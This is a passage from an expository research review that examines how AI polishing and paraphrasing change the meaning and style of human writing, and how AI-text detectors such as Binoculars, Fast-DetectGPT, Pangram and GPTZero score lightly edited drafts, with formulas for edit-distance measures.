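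Asking for a revision "for grammar" is much closer to asking for light polish, and it changed the essays far less. With no comments attached, the three models shifted the essays' embeddings by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding model. On a second embedding model, Gemini shifted them by 0.039 when revising for grammar and 0.347 when asked for a "minimal" rewrite. GPT-5 mini shifted them by 0.051 for grammar and 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrite.

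Attaching the expert's comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift on the first embedding model, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. This is unsurprising because the comments asked for better claims and evidence, which conflicts with a request to fix grammar. The abstract's statement that models alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits refers to this combination, which few people would use for proofreading.

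A small average shift can hide a serious error. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, editing for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reverses the student's reason, drops the "perhaps" and adds a condition. The argument no longer makes sense, because drawbacks that do not outweigh the benefits are no reason to wait. Yet most of the sentence's words are unchanged, and an embedding of the whole essay would probably change very little.

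This weakness of embeddings also affects the studies that find meaning largely intact. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, then compared the rewrites with the originals using MiniLM, one of the embedding models in the self-driving car study. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and van Nuenen concluded that the rewrites mainly changed style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes a similar result from Sourati and colleagues, who studied 880,000 texts and found that the core content stayed the same while the texts became more uniform and less complex.

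These findings conflict less than they seem to. The self-driving car study compared models with writers revising their own work, while van Nuenen compared rewrites with unrelated texts. A rewrite can be far closer to its source than to any other text and still differ from it much more than the writer's own revision would. Neither comparison can establish that the individual claims survived; someone has to check that by reading the two versions side by side.

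### Paraphrasing a text again and again

Style is easier to test, because software that identifies writers by their style existed long before ChatGPT. Tripto and colleagues used such software to test the effects of repeated paraphrasing, in a study released in 2023 and published at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their models are now several generations old, but the experiment still clearly shows how quickly a style can disappear.

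The study used seven datasets: news articles, items from a technology newsletter, scientific abstracts, short stories, Yelp reviews, and opinions and explanations from two Reddit forums. Each dataset had texts by human writers and six language models (ChatGPT, PaLM2, LLaMA, GLM, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX). The models had continued the first 30 words of the human texts, so all seven sources covered the same topics and a classifier could not use topic to tell them apart.

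The researchers trained classifiers on half of the texts to identify each text's source. They then paraphrased the other half three times, each time starting from the previous version. Two of the four paraphrasers, ChatGPT and PaLM2, were general language models and also among the seven sources. The other two, Pegasus and Dipper, were built for paraphrasing. Pegasus works sentence by sentence, while Dipper handles a whole text and lets the user set how much to vary the words and their order.

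The table shows the F1 of the best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, averaged over the datasets. An answer counts as correct if it names the original source. Random guessing among seven sources would score about 0.14.

| Paraphraser | Original text | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
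| Dipper | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The first ChatGPT paraphrase cut the score by 57 percent, and each of the next two cut what was left by only about 6 percent, probably because they started from text already in ChatGPT's style. Dipper's effect shrank more slowly. In a seven-round test, Dipper brought the score for scientific abstracts down from 0.73 to 0.15, about the level of guessing, while the score for ChatGPT's paraphrases settled at around 0.3. Style therefore doesn't disappear at the steady rate that the comparison with the planks of Theseus's ship suggests.

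To find out why the classifiers failed, Tripto and colleagues measured how far each paraphrase had moved from the original in style, using 623 features such as punctuation and the frequency of common words, and in content, using an embedding. Style shifted much more than content, with a large change in the first round of paraphrasing and small ones afterwards. The classifiers' scores fell as the style shifted, as expected, since the classifiers had little besides style to use. The correlation was statistically significant. The effect was larger for informal texts such as Reddit posts and reviews than for news and abstracts, whose original style varies less from one source to another.

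### A lost style and a new author

Tripto and colleagues scored the same classifiers under the two assumptions that researchers make about paraphrases. In the "traditional" scenario, the original source remains the author, while in the "alternative" scenario, the paraphrasing model becomes the author. For texts paraphrased once by ChatGPT, the classifier's average score fell by 57.1 percent in the traditional scenario but by only 6.9 percent in the alternative one. On news articles, it fell from 0.72 to 0.26 when the correct answer was the original source, and to 0.65 when it was ChatGPT.

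The better score in the alternative scenario shows only that ChatGPT's paraphrases resemble its other writing, not that ChatGPT has become the author. The classifier learned to recognize styles, and the alternative scenario changes the correct labels to match the style it recognizes.

The classifier's mistakes show how the inference fails. It can only choose among the sources it was trained on, and Dipper was not one of them. It attributed Dipper's paraphrases to all seven sources, so many texts had lost one style without consistently acquiring any other source's style. In another test, the researchers left ChatGPT out of the training data, and the classifier assigned most of ChatGPT's paraphrases to a different language model. If the classifier's label determined authorship, that model would be the author of texts it had never processed.

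In a further test, the researchers trained BERT to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's and tried it on ChatGPT's paraphrases. In the traditional scenario, it had to tell paraphrased human texts from paraphrased ChatGPT texts. In the alternative scenario, it had to tell untouched human texts from paraphrased ones. On news articles, it scored 0.83 in the traditional scenario and 0.60 in the alternative one. On explanations from Reddit, it scored 0.51 in the traditional scenario and 0.88 in the alternative one. If the higher score identified the true author, ChatGPT would become the author of a Reddit post by paraphrasing it, but not of a news article paraphrased under the same instruction.

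The loss of style still matters to someone evaluating style, such as a poetry judge. But the classifier is unsuitable for questions about ideas, because it can fail completely on a text even when every point came from the person who drafted it.

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested whether classifiers could tell people's ideas from those of language models. They took 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021, old enough for the ideas to be human, and had models extract the research problem from each and propose their own solutions. Models then summarized both the human and the machine solutions in three paragraphs, and rewrote the summaries four more times: as a general paraphrase, a version for non-experts, a brief summary and a detailed technical account.

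After the first stage, the best classifier had an F1 score of 92 out of 100, even though a model had worded every text. After the fifth, no classifier reached 65, where random guessing would score about 50. Shahriar and colleagues report an average decline of 25.4 percent, but their results table shows a decline of 25.4 points, from about 84 to about 59, or 30 percent.

The experiment fixed the origin of each idea at the start, so it stayed the same at every stage. Shahriar and colleagues hold that a human idea remains human even after heavy paraphrasing by a model. The fall in accuracy therefore measures how fast the evidence of an idea's origin fades. It does not show ideas gradually passing from people to machines.

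They conclude that the classifiers relied on surface wording, such as the models' frequent use of "adaptive" and "hybrid", rather than on the ideas. This is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate wording from ideas. Several of the rewriting instructions also shortened or simplified the text, which removes details of the idea along with its vocabulary. Versions for non-experts were the hardest to classify, about 3 points below average, and even an expert reader might struggle to identify the source of an idea from a summary without its technical content.

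### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

Tripto and colleagues asked for a paraphrase of similar length, but didn't ask for the style to be preserved. Newer models might preserve it better when asked to. Van Nuenen tested this in March 2026 with three instructions: to improve a story while preserving its meaning, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The 300 stories came from oral histories, Reddit posts and similar sources, and averaged 244 words.

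The study tracks 13 features of style, including contractions, first-person pronouns, word length and variety of vocabulary. It expresses each change as Cohen's $d$, the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives the average size of $d$ over the 13 features.

| Model | "Improve" | "Rewrite" | "Improve", keeping the author's voice |
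|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32 percent. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 changed the style less when asked only to improve a story than either of the other models did when asked to preserve the voice.

When simply asked to improve the stories, all three models changed each of the 13 features in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31 percent and first-person pronouns by 9 percent, while commas increased by 67 percent. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26 to 72 percent. The stories also became somewhat more alike. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features, and their overall spread was 9 percent smaller. Contractions became rarer in transcribed speech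 but slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, which suggests that the models move both informal and formal texts toward a common style.

Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the growth in emotional words and word length by about 55 percent, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and common function words by only 10 to 15 percent. Writers can therefore prevent some of the embellishment more easily than they can keep their usual word choices.

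Some of the changes affect both style and meaning. The rewritten stories had fewer causal words such as "because", more abstract nouns, and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". A narrator who was explaining events as they happened became one who had already drawn a lesson from them. Telling the model to preserve the voice did not prevent the loss of causal words or the increase in hindsight.

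Asking a model to preserve a writer's voice sometimes seems to have the opposite effect. One writer described noticing that a stranger in an online group had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and ended, "I just made someone's day better!" Given this instruction, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and turned the ending into a reflection on how a small kindness was "exactly what another person needed to hear". Van Nuenen suggests that the model treats the request as permission to make a voice more expressive. The example is extreme and was chosen for the size of its effect.

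Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewrite to its source among the 300 originals by style alone, using features such as word length and the variety of letter sequences. When the prompt simply asked for improvement, the match was correct for 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's. Guessing would be correct 0.3 percent of the time. The study had only one text per writer, so it could not check how often a second, unedited text would match, and the low rates therefore do not show how recognizable each writer was to begin with. They are consistent with the older finding that style fades much faster than content.

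These results cover the heavier end of light rewriting, as well as rewriting too heavy to count as light, because none of the three instructions requested a light polish. Asking a model to "improve" a story tends to produce larger changes than asking it to correct the grammar.

Another approach is to show the model examples of the person's writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples by one of 400 authors and a summary of a text by the same author, then asked for a new text in that author's style. A program trained to tell whether two texts share an author compared the result with the author's real text. It classified them as by the same person in about 95 to 97 percent of cases for news and emails, 50 to 66 percent for Reddit posts and 17 to 21 percent for blogs.

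The program probably gave high scores for news mostly because of subject and genre, since models that had seen no samples already scored 93 to 94 percent there. For blogs, the samples roughly doubled the score from a very low base. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. The task was harder than polishing, because the models saw only a summary and had none of the author's wording to keep. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

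Writers can also try to restore their style by hand. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people supply details for personal texts such as wedding vows or an apology, then edit a language model's draft until it sounded like them. The participants also wrote comparable texts without help. Measured with an embedding model trained to compare style, the edited drafts were closer to each person's own writing than the unedited drafts were, and further from the language model's. But they were still closer to the language model's style than to the person's, and they resembled other participants' edited drafts more than the person's own unaided writing.

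The participants still considered their edited drafts as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone. The heavy users in the happiness experiment had said the opposite about their essays, perhaps because many of them did little editing. Working on a text seems to make people feel that it is their own before measurements show that it is. However, the measurements may be too strict, because they register differences that readers may never notice. Van Nuenen acknowledges that it is still unclear which changes in style people can perceive.

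## How AI-text detectors score lightly polished writing

Detectors respond to the changes in style that a rewrite makes, even if human readers don't notice them. Developers built most detectors to separate human writing from AI-generated text, so a test on lightly polished drafts measures how often a detector flags them rather than how often it is wrong.

AI-text detectors fall into two main families. Zero-shot detectors use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is, and need few or no examples of AI writing. Trained classifiers learn from large collections of texts labeled "human" or "AI".

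### Measuring how predictable a text is

The next-token probabilities that a language model uses to write can also score an existing text. A zero-shot detector runs the text through a model, notes the probability of each token that actually comes next, and averages the logarithms. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, this average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

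A text's average log-likelihood, $\ell(x)$, is negative, and values closer to zero mean the text is more predictable. Log-perplexity is $-\ell(x)$. AI-generated text usually has a higher average log-likelihood than human text because models tend to produce likely words, while people choose words to fit what they mean.

Correcting a draft usually raises its average log-likelihood too. In the library complaint, "their" is a likely word after "the two staff who lost", and "there" is a very unlikely one. Suppose that each of the 40 words is one token, that the four errors each have a probability of 0.001 and their corrections 0.3, and that the other 36 words have an average log-probability of −2.5. Correcting the four errors then raises the average log-likelihood from −2.94 to −2.37.

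Other edits can make text less predictable. The light polish of the complaint replaces "anyway" with "regardless", a rarer word that may well be harder to predict. Whether a polish raises predictability overall depends on how much of it corrects errors and how much introduces rarer words.

The detector also lacks the instruction and draft that the polishing model worked from. The words "library" and "Mondays" are nearly certain given the draft, but without it, a council's decision to close a library on Mondays is hard to predict. The resident's facts therefore make the paraphrase less predictable than its smooth wording suggests.

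In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call the general difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. To a detector without access to the request, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are an improbable pair, so the text had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under model 1 by the log-perplexity one would expect if model 2 had chosen each word in the same contexts:

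$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log P_1(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_v P_2(v \mid x_{<i}) \log P_1(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its effect cancels. Human texts average about 1, and Binoculars marks anything below 0.901 as AI, including the capybara text, which scored 0.73.

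Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare the words in a text with the alternatives that a model would have considered likely at the same positions. Their score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log P(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average log-probability the text would have if the model redrew every word at random from its own predictions, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose that at each of 50 positions a model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A text that uses the likeliest word every time scores about 4.5, while one that uses the three words 35, 10 and 5 times scores 0. In tests on older models, human passages clustered near 0 and machine-generated ones near 3.

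Both methods measure how closely a text resembles a model's writing, not where the text came from. The US Constitution, for example, scores 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the AI range, because models have effectively memorized it.

Correcting grammar can also shift a detector's score too little to change the classification. Hans and colleagues ran the detector Binoculars on essays by learners of English and on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays. The two sets of scores overlapped almost entirely, and Binoculars correctly classed 99.67 percent of the essays in each set as human.

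### Two labels and a third kind of text

A trained classifier turns a text into a list of numbers $h(x)$ and combines them into a single score:

$$p_{\text{AI}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}, \qquad p_{\text{human}}(x) = 1 - p_{\text{AI}}(x)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, the constant $b$, and usually how the classifier computes $h(x)$, until human examples score near 0 and AI examples near 1. The developer doesn't specify which features should count, so any feature more common under one label can raise or lower the score.

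Some features of AI writing are also common in AI-edited text. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited texts as in human ones, "consequently" about 21 times as often and "additionally" 6 times as often. A classifier that has learned to associate such words with AI will give a human draft a higher score if a model inserts a few of them.

The probabilities for "human" and "AI" always add up to 1, even though neither label describes a polished text well. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier rates the two labels as equally likely, not that half of the text is AI-written, since the training examples would not have included text labeled as half AI-written.

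Two classifiers can also be equally good at telling human text from AI text but disagree about polished text. If one relies mainly on vocabulary and the other on organization, both would separate a student's essay from a chatbot's. The paraphrased library complaint has a model's vocabulary and the resident's organization, so probably only the first classifier would flag it. Accuracy on purely human and purely AI text therefore does little to predict how a detector will score polished drafts, and researchers have to test those separately.

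### Minimal polish and major polish

*Almost AI, Almost Human*, by Saha and Feizi, tests detectors on a dataset called APT-Eval. The dataset starts from 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. Five models polished these texts to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", and to seven percentages, from 1 to 75 percent of the words. Saha and Feizi discarded versions whose meaning, as measured by an embedding, had moved too far from the original, which left about 15,000 samples. They ran twelve detectors on them: four trained classifiers, five detectors based on statistics such as predictability, and the commercial products ZeroGPT, GPTZero and Pangram.

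Depending on the detector, 10 to 75 percent of human texts were flagged as AI-generated after extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. In one blog post, this polishing added commas and capitals and changed "better then i expected" to "better than I expected". GLTR, a 2019 tool based on how highly a model ranks each word, flagged 6.8 percent of the untouched texts and 40.9 percent of those with extremely minor polish. It flagged 26.9 percent of the texts polished with a request to change only 1 percent of the words. Such a large increase from so few edits suggests that many human texts already scored just below the threshold for being flagged.

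Saha and Feizi chose each detector's threshold to maximize its accuracy on 300 human texts and 300 AI-generated ones. The thresholds were 0.03 for GPTZero and 0.01 for Pangram, so a text that Pangram scored as 2 percent likely to be AI was flagged. Pangram flagged none of the untouched human texts at this threshold, but its accuracy of 87.5 percent implies that it missed a quarter of the AI-generated ones. At a more ordinary threshold of 0.5, the detectors would have flagged fewer polished texts and missed more AI-generated ones.

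Saha and Feizi also report that most detectors barely distinguish minor from major polish. OpenAI's RoBERTa-large classifier, released in 2019 to detect GPT-2 text, flagged 47.7 percent of texts with minor polish and 52.0 percent of those with major polish. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1 percent of texts when the polishing model was asked to change 1 percent of the words, and 9.6 percent when it was asked to change 75 percent. The actual amount of editing differed less than those requests suggest. On a scale where 0 means no change, GPT-4o's versions had an average edit distance of 0.02 for the 1 percent request and only 0.38 for the 75 percent request.

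The averages across all twelve detectors show that the separation depends on which model did the polishing.

| Polishing model | Edit distance, extremely minor | Flag rate | Edit distance, major | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 28% | 0.65 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 27% | 0.77 | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 32% | 0.59 | 53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.41 | 45% | 0.51 | 50% |

The flag rate nearly doubled from the lightest to the heaviest polish with Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed with GPT-4o, and fell from 25 to 21 percent with DeepSeek-V3.

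Saha and Feizi conclude that detectors penalize people who use older or smaller models, since the average flag rate was 46 percent for Llama 2 and 23 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Some of Llama 2's extra flags reflect extra editing, because it changed far more of the text than the other models, measured by edit distance, when asked for an extremely minor polish. But the amount of editing doesn't explain the whole difference. When asked for a major polish, Llama 2 changed less than GPT-4o and was still flagged much more often (50 against 32 percent).

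Flag rates also varied with the kind of text. With extremely minor polishing, detectors flagged 33 to 56 percent of speeches, depending on the polishing model, and 16 to 31 percent of paper abstracts. When GPT-4o polished the abstracts, the flag rate fell from 18 percent for extremely minor polish to 10 percent for major polish, so the more heavily edited abstracts were more likely to pass as human-written.

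### Newer versions of the commercial detectors

Two of the commercial products tested in APT-Eval have since changed. As late as October 2025, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used version 2 of Pangram, whose labels mostly expressed confidence, such as "Possibly AI" and "Highly Likely AI". Pangram 3.0, released in December 2025, added labels for light and moderate AI assistance. GPTZero now also separates "Mixed" text from "Human" and "AI". The APT-Eval figures for these two products are therefore best treated as historical, but anyone can still run Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and the RoBERTa classifiers, which are published research tools.

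More recent tests show that detectors have clearly improved on untouched human writing but still give inconsistent results on rewritten text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to "sound better and more human-like", then applied a threshold of 0.5 to the scores from Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero.

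| Text | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts, rewritten | 64% | 38% |
| New abstracts that the model wrote from the same papers | 97% | 84% |

Karr and colleagues call the rewrites "light", but many are probably closer to paraphrases, because the instruction asked for better prose and didn't limit the model to corrections. The flag rates for rewrites of abstracts from 2023–25 were higher, at 80 and 49 percent. Pangram also flagged 15 percent of the untouched abstracts from those years, and GPTZero flagged 9 percent. Some of the people who wrote them may have used AI, so Karr and colleagues don't call these flags errors.

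The scores for rewritten text tend to be extreme. At least a quarter of the rewritten 2013–15 abstracts received Pangram's maximum score of 1.000, and another quarter received 0.143 or less, although the same model rewrote them all with the same instruction. Moving the threshold therefore makes little difference. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced Pangram's flag rate for the 2023–25 rewrites only from 80.1 to 79.8 percent.

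*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026) used Pangram's labels instead of a threshold. Pangram gave an AI label to only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labeled between 26.5 percent (social sciences) and 45.2 percent (health sciences) of AI-rewritten abstracts "fully human-written". The share depended strongly on which model did the rewriting, so, as in APT-Eval, two researchers who ask different chatbots for the same rewrite can get different detector results.

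Adding a middle label to a detector that has only two is sensible, but it introduces new errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "Mixed" also counted as AI use, and GPTZero's was about ten times as high when "Mixed" labels and low-confidence results both counted. An applicant whose essay is labeled "Mixed" may have polished it with AI or may not have used AI at all. Some newer detectors predict a degree of editing, as *MixDetect* (2026) does for each word.

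### Polished articles in Arabic

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) repeated the APT-Eval experiment in Arabic. The researchers took 400 human-written articles from 2020 or earlier and had ten models polish them by 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent, for a total of 16,400 texts including the originals. They had to paste texts into the commercial detectors by hand, so they tested those detectors on 100 articles and their polished versions.

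Almohaimeed and colleagues report accuracy as the share of polished texts that a detector still called human. The table converts these shares to flag rates for the 10 percent request. It also gives a rough estimate of how many words each model actually changed, based on the vocabulary overlap between the original and polished versions.

| Polishing model | Words changed (estimate) | Originality.AI | ZeroGPT |
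|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% | 38% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 77% | 67% |
| Llama 4 17B | 21% | 29% | 57% |
| Mistral | 21% | 88% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 24% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 88% | 66% |

Originality.AI's flag rate rose from 8 to 88 percent after "slight" polishing by Mistral or Gemma 3. But Gemma changed more than a third of the words. Claude, the only one of these models that stayed within the 10 percent limit, raised the flag rate by just 2 points.

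Mistral and Llama 4 are more useful to compare because they changed about the same share of words. Originality.AI flagged 88 percent of Mistral's versions and 29 percent of Llama 4's. This is stronger evidence than APT-Eval's that a detector's results can depend on which model edited the text, not just on how much it changed. Almohaimeed and colleagues suggest that Originality.AI was trained on more text from some models than from others, which is plausible, but they had no access to the training data.

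The exact figures warrant some caution because Originality.AI's results for the 10 and 25 percent requests are identical for all ten models, even though most models made noticeably larger changes at 25 percent. The match is unlikely to be chance and may be a mistake in the table.

The study also used general language models as detectors by asking them to answer "AI" or "Human". GPT-4o flagged under 1 percent of the untouched articles and at most about 5 percent of those with 10 percent polish. These low rates are of little value because GPT-4o also flagged only 15.5 percent of the articles that were entirely AI-generated.

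### Human editors and writers working in a second language

People who write in a second language have particular reason to have their drafts polished, and many paid human editors to do it before chatbots existed. Human editing is also a useful test of detectors because it changes the language of a text without involving AI. If a detector's scores shift after the editing, it must be responding to something other than AI involvement.

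Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three authors. Each document is paired with a native-speaking editor's revision. Company policy lets editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but forbids AI rewriting. People wrote and edited the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, so any of these texts that a detector labels as AI-written is a false positive.

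The researchers tested 13 publicly available detectors, none of them commercial. The table shows five whose scores had room to rise or fall. The last column gives the average change in score as Cohen's $d$, where a positive number means the edited version scored as more AI-like.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Change in score ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.5% | 26.4% | +0.28 |
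| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 24.7% | 30.1% | +0.21 |
| RoBERTa | Classifier | 92.7% | 94.4% | +0.09 |
| RADAR | Classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% | −0.27 |
| MAGE | Classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% | −0.36 |

The same edits made documents score as more AI-like on some detectors and more human-like on others. Heavier editing generally shifted each detector's scores further in the same direction, but the amount of editing explained at most 4 percent of the variation in any detector's scores.

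Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which raises the scores of detectors that measure predictability, while classifiers respond to other patterns they have learned. MAGE, for example, may have learned to associate fluent prose with its human examples. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the RoBERTa classifier's scores moved in the same direction as those of the zero-shot detectors.

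The flag rates are less reliable than the changes in score. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.5 to all of them. For the detector that uses average log-likelihood, their conversion marks any text above −5 as AI. Even the misspelled library complaint, at −2.94 in the example above, would be far above that cutoff. The detector flagged more than 99 percent of the documents, more because of the threshold than because of the method.

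Binoculars flagged almost no documents in the study, but that result is also hard to interpret. Park and colleagues give a formula that converts the Binoculars ratio into a score that rises with the ratio, but in the original method a low ratio indicates AI text. Unless they inverted the ratio first, they were flagging the texts that look most human under the original method.

AI polishing can also move scores in either direction. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of this bias. Seven detectors of the time flagged an average of 61 percent of 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, but only 5 percent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording, probably because learners use a smaller vocabulary.

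Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flag rate fell from 61 to 12 percent. When ChatGPT simplified the word choices in the American students' essays to sound more like a non-native speaker's, their flag rate rose from 5 to 57 percent. The polished TOEFL essays contained more AI wording than the originals, yet the detectors were far more likely to classify them as human-written, because the richer vocabulary made them less predictable.

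Most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, and their results do not carry over to current products. Only a year later, Binoculars made almost no mistakes on learners' essays. The risk for a writer who isn't confident in English has probably reversed since 2023. Back then, detectors were likely to flag an essay written without help, and having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary was a way to avoid this. The current versions of Pangram and GPTZero seldom flag untouched human writing, at least in published abstracts and application essays, but they often flag text that a model has rewritten. A writer who still runs their own draft through a chatbot to make it sound more native may therefore make it more likely to be flagged.

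Asking a chatbot only for corrections should reduce the risk that a detector flags the text as AI-written. If "there" is corrected to "their", a detector can't tell whether a friend, a paid editor or a chatbot made the change. But a draft with more errors needs more corrections, and chatbots often change more than the user requested. The same request to fix the English is therefore likely to leave more of the model's wording in a second-language writer's text than in a native speaker's.

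A school that treats every flag as misconduct would then penalize these writers more often, even if its detector worked equally well on everyone's untouched prose. Keeping the original draft gives a writer some protection, and Karr and colleagues recommend that institutions look at drafts and revision histories alongside any score. The size of the remaining disadvantage is unknown, because none of these studies applied the same AI polish to drafts by native and non-native writers and then ran both through a current commercial detector.

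## Measuring how much of a text an AI has changed

A detector's flag does not show whether a model corrected four spelling mistakes or added a new argument. A teacher who allows spelling corrections but forbids new arguments needs to know how much the model changed. If the writer kept the original draft, a program can compare it with the finished text. Otherwise, the program has to estimate the change from the finished text alone, which is much harder.

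### Comparing two versions

The edit ratio used for the library complaint is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of words to insert, delete or substitute, divided by the length of the longer text. A program finds the distance by working through ever longer beginnings of the two texts. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the draft and the first $j$ words of the edited version. Then $D(i,0) = i$, $D(0,j) = j$, and

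$$D(i,j) = \min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c_{ij}\,\}$$

The three options are to delete a word of the draft, insert a word of the edited version, or pair the two words. Pairing adds no steps if the words are the same ($c_{ij} = 0$) and one step if they differ ($c_{ij} = 1$).

Jaccard distance ignores the order of words and how often each occurs. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in the two texts, it is the share of all those words that appear in only one text:

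$$J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The resident's 40-word draft contains 37 different words, because "the" occurs three times and "on" twice. The light polish also contains 37 different words, and 30 of them are in the draft. Together, the two versions contain 44 different words, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 30/44, or 0.32.

| Version | Levenshtein distance | Edit ratio | Different words shared | Jaccard distance |
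|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar only | 4 | 0.10 | 33 of 41 | 0.20 |
| Light polish | 8 | 0.20 | 30 of 44 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase | 28 | 0.70 | 13 of 60 | 0.78 |
| Full rewrite | 43 | 0.98 | 7 of 69 | 0.90 |

The two measures rank the four versions in the same order, but they give different results when a model rearranges words. Suppose a model changes "The council closed our library on Mondays to save money" to "To save money, the council closed our library on Mondays". The edit ratio is 0.60, because three of the ten words are deleted at one end and inserted at the other. The Jaccard distance is 0, because both sentences contain the same words.

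Neither measure recognizes synonyms. Thai and colleagues, who developed the EditLens model, therefore use a measure they call soft n-grams. It lists every phrase within a certain range of lengths in both texts and compares the phrases' embeddings. If $G(x)$ and $G(y)$ are the phrases in the draft and the edited version, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(x,y) = \frac{\text{number of } p \in G(y) \text{ with } \cos(p,q) \ge \tau \text{ for some } q \in G(x)}{\text{number of phrases in } G(y)}$$

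At $\tau = 1$, only identical phrases match. Eight of the nine two-word phrases in the rearranged sentence also occur in the original, so the overlap is 0.89. With a lower $\tau$, "two employees" could match "two staff". Cuts barely lower the overlap, however. If a model only drops the resident's last sentence, every remaining phrase still has a match and the overlap is 1.

Thai and colleagues also measure the cosine distance $s$ between embeddings of the two whole texts, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

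$$\tilde{s} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le 0.03 \\ (s - 0.03)/0.12 & \text{if } 0.03 < s < 0.15 \\ 1 & \text{if } s \ge 0.15 \end{cases}$$

After rescaling, a cosine distance of 0.06 becomes 0.25, and one of 0.09 becomes 0.5. Two texts with a value of 1 can still have something in common. Thai and colleagues chose 0.15 because it best separated heavily edited texts from texts that a model had written from scratch to match the human ones.

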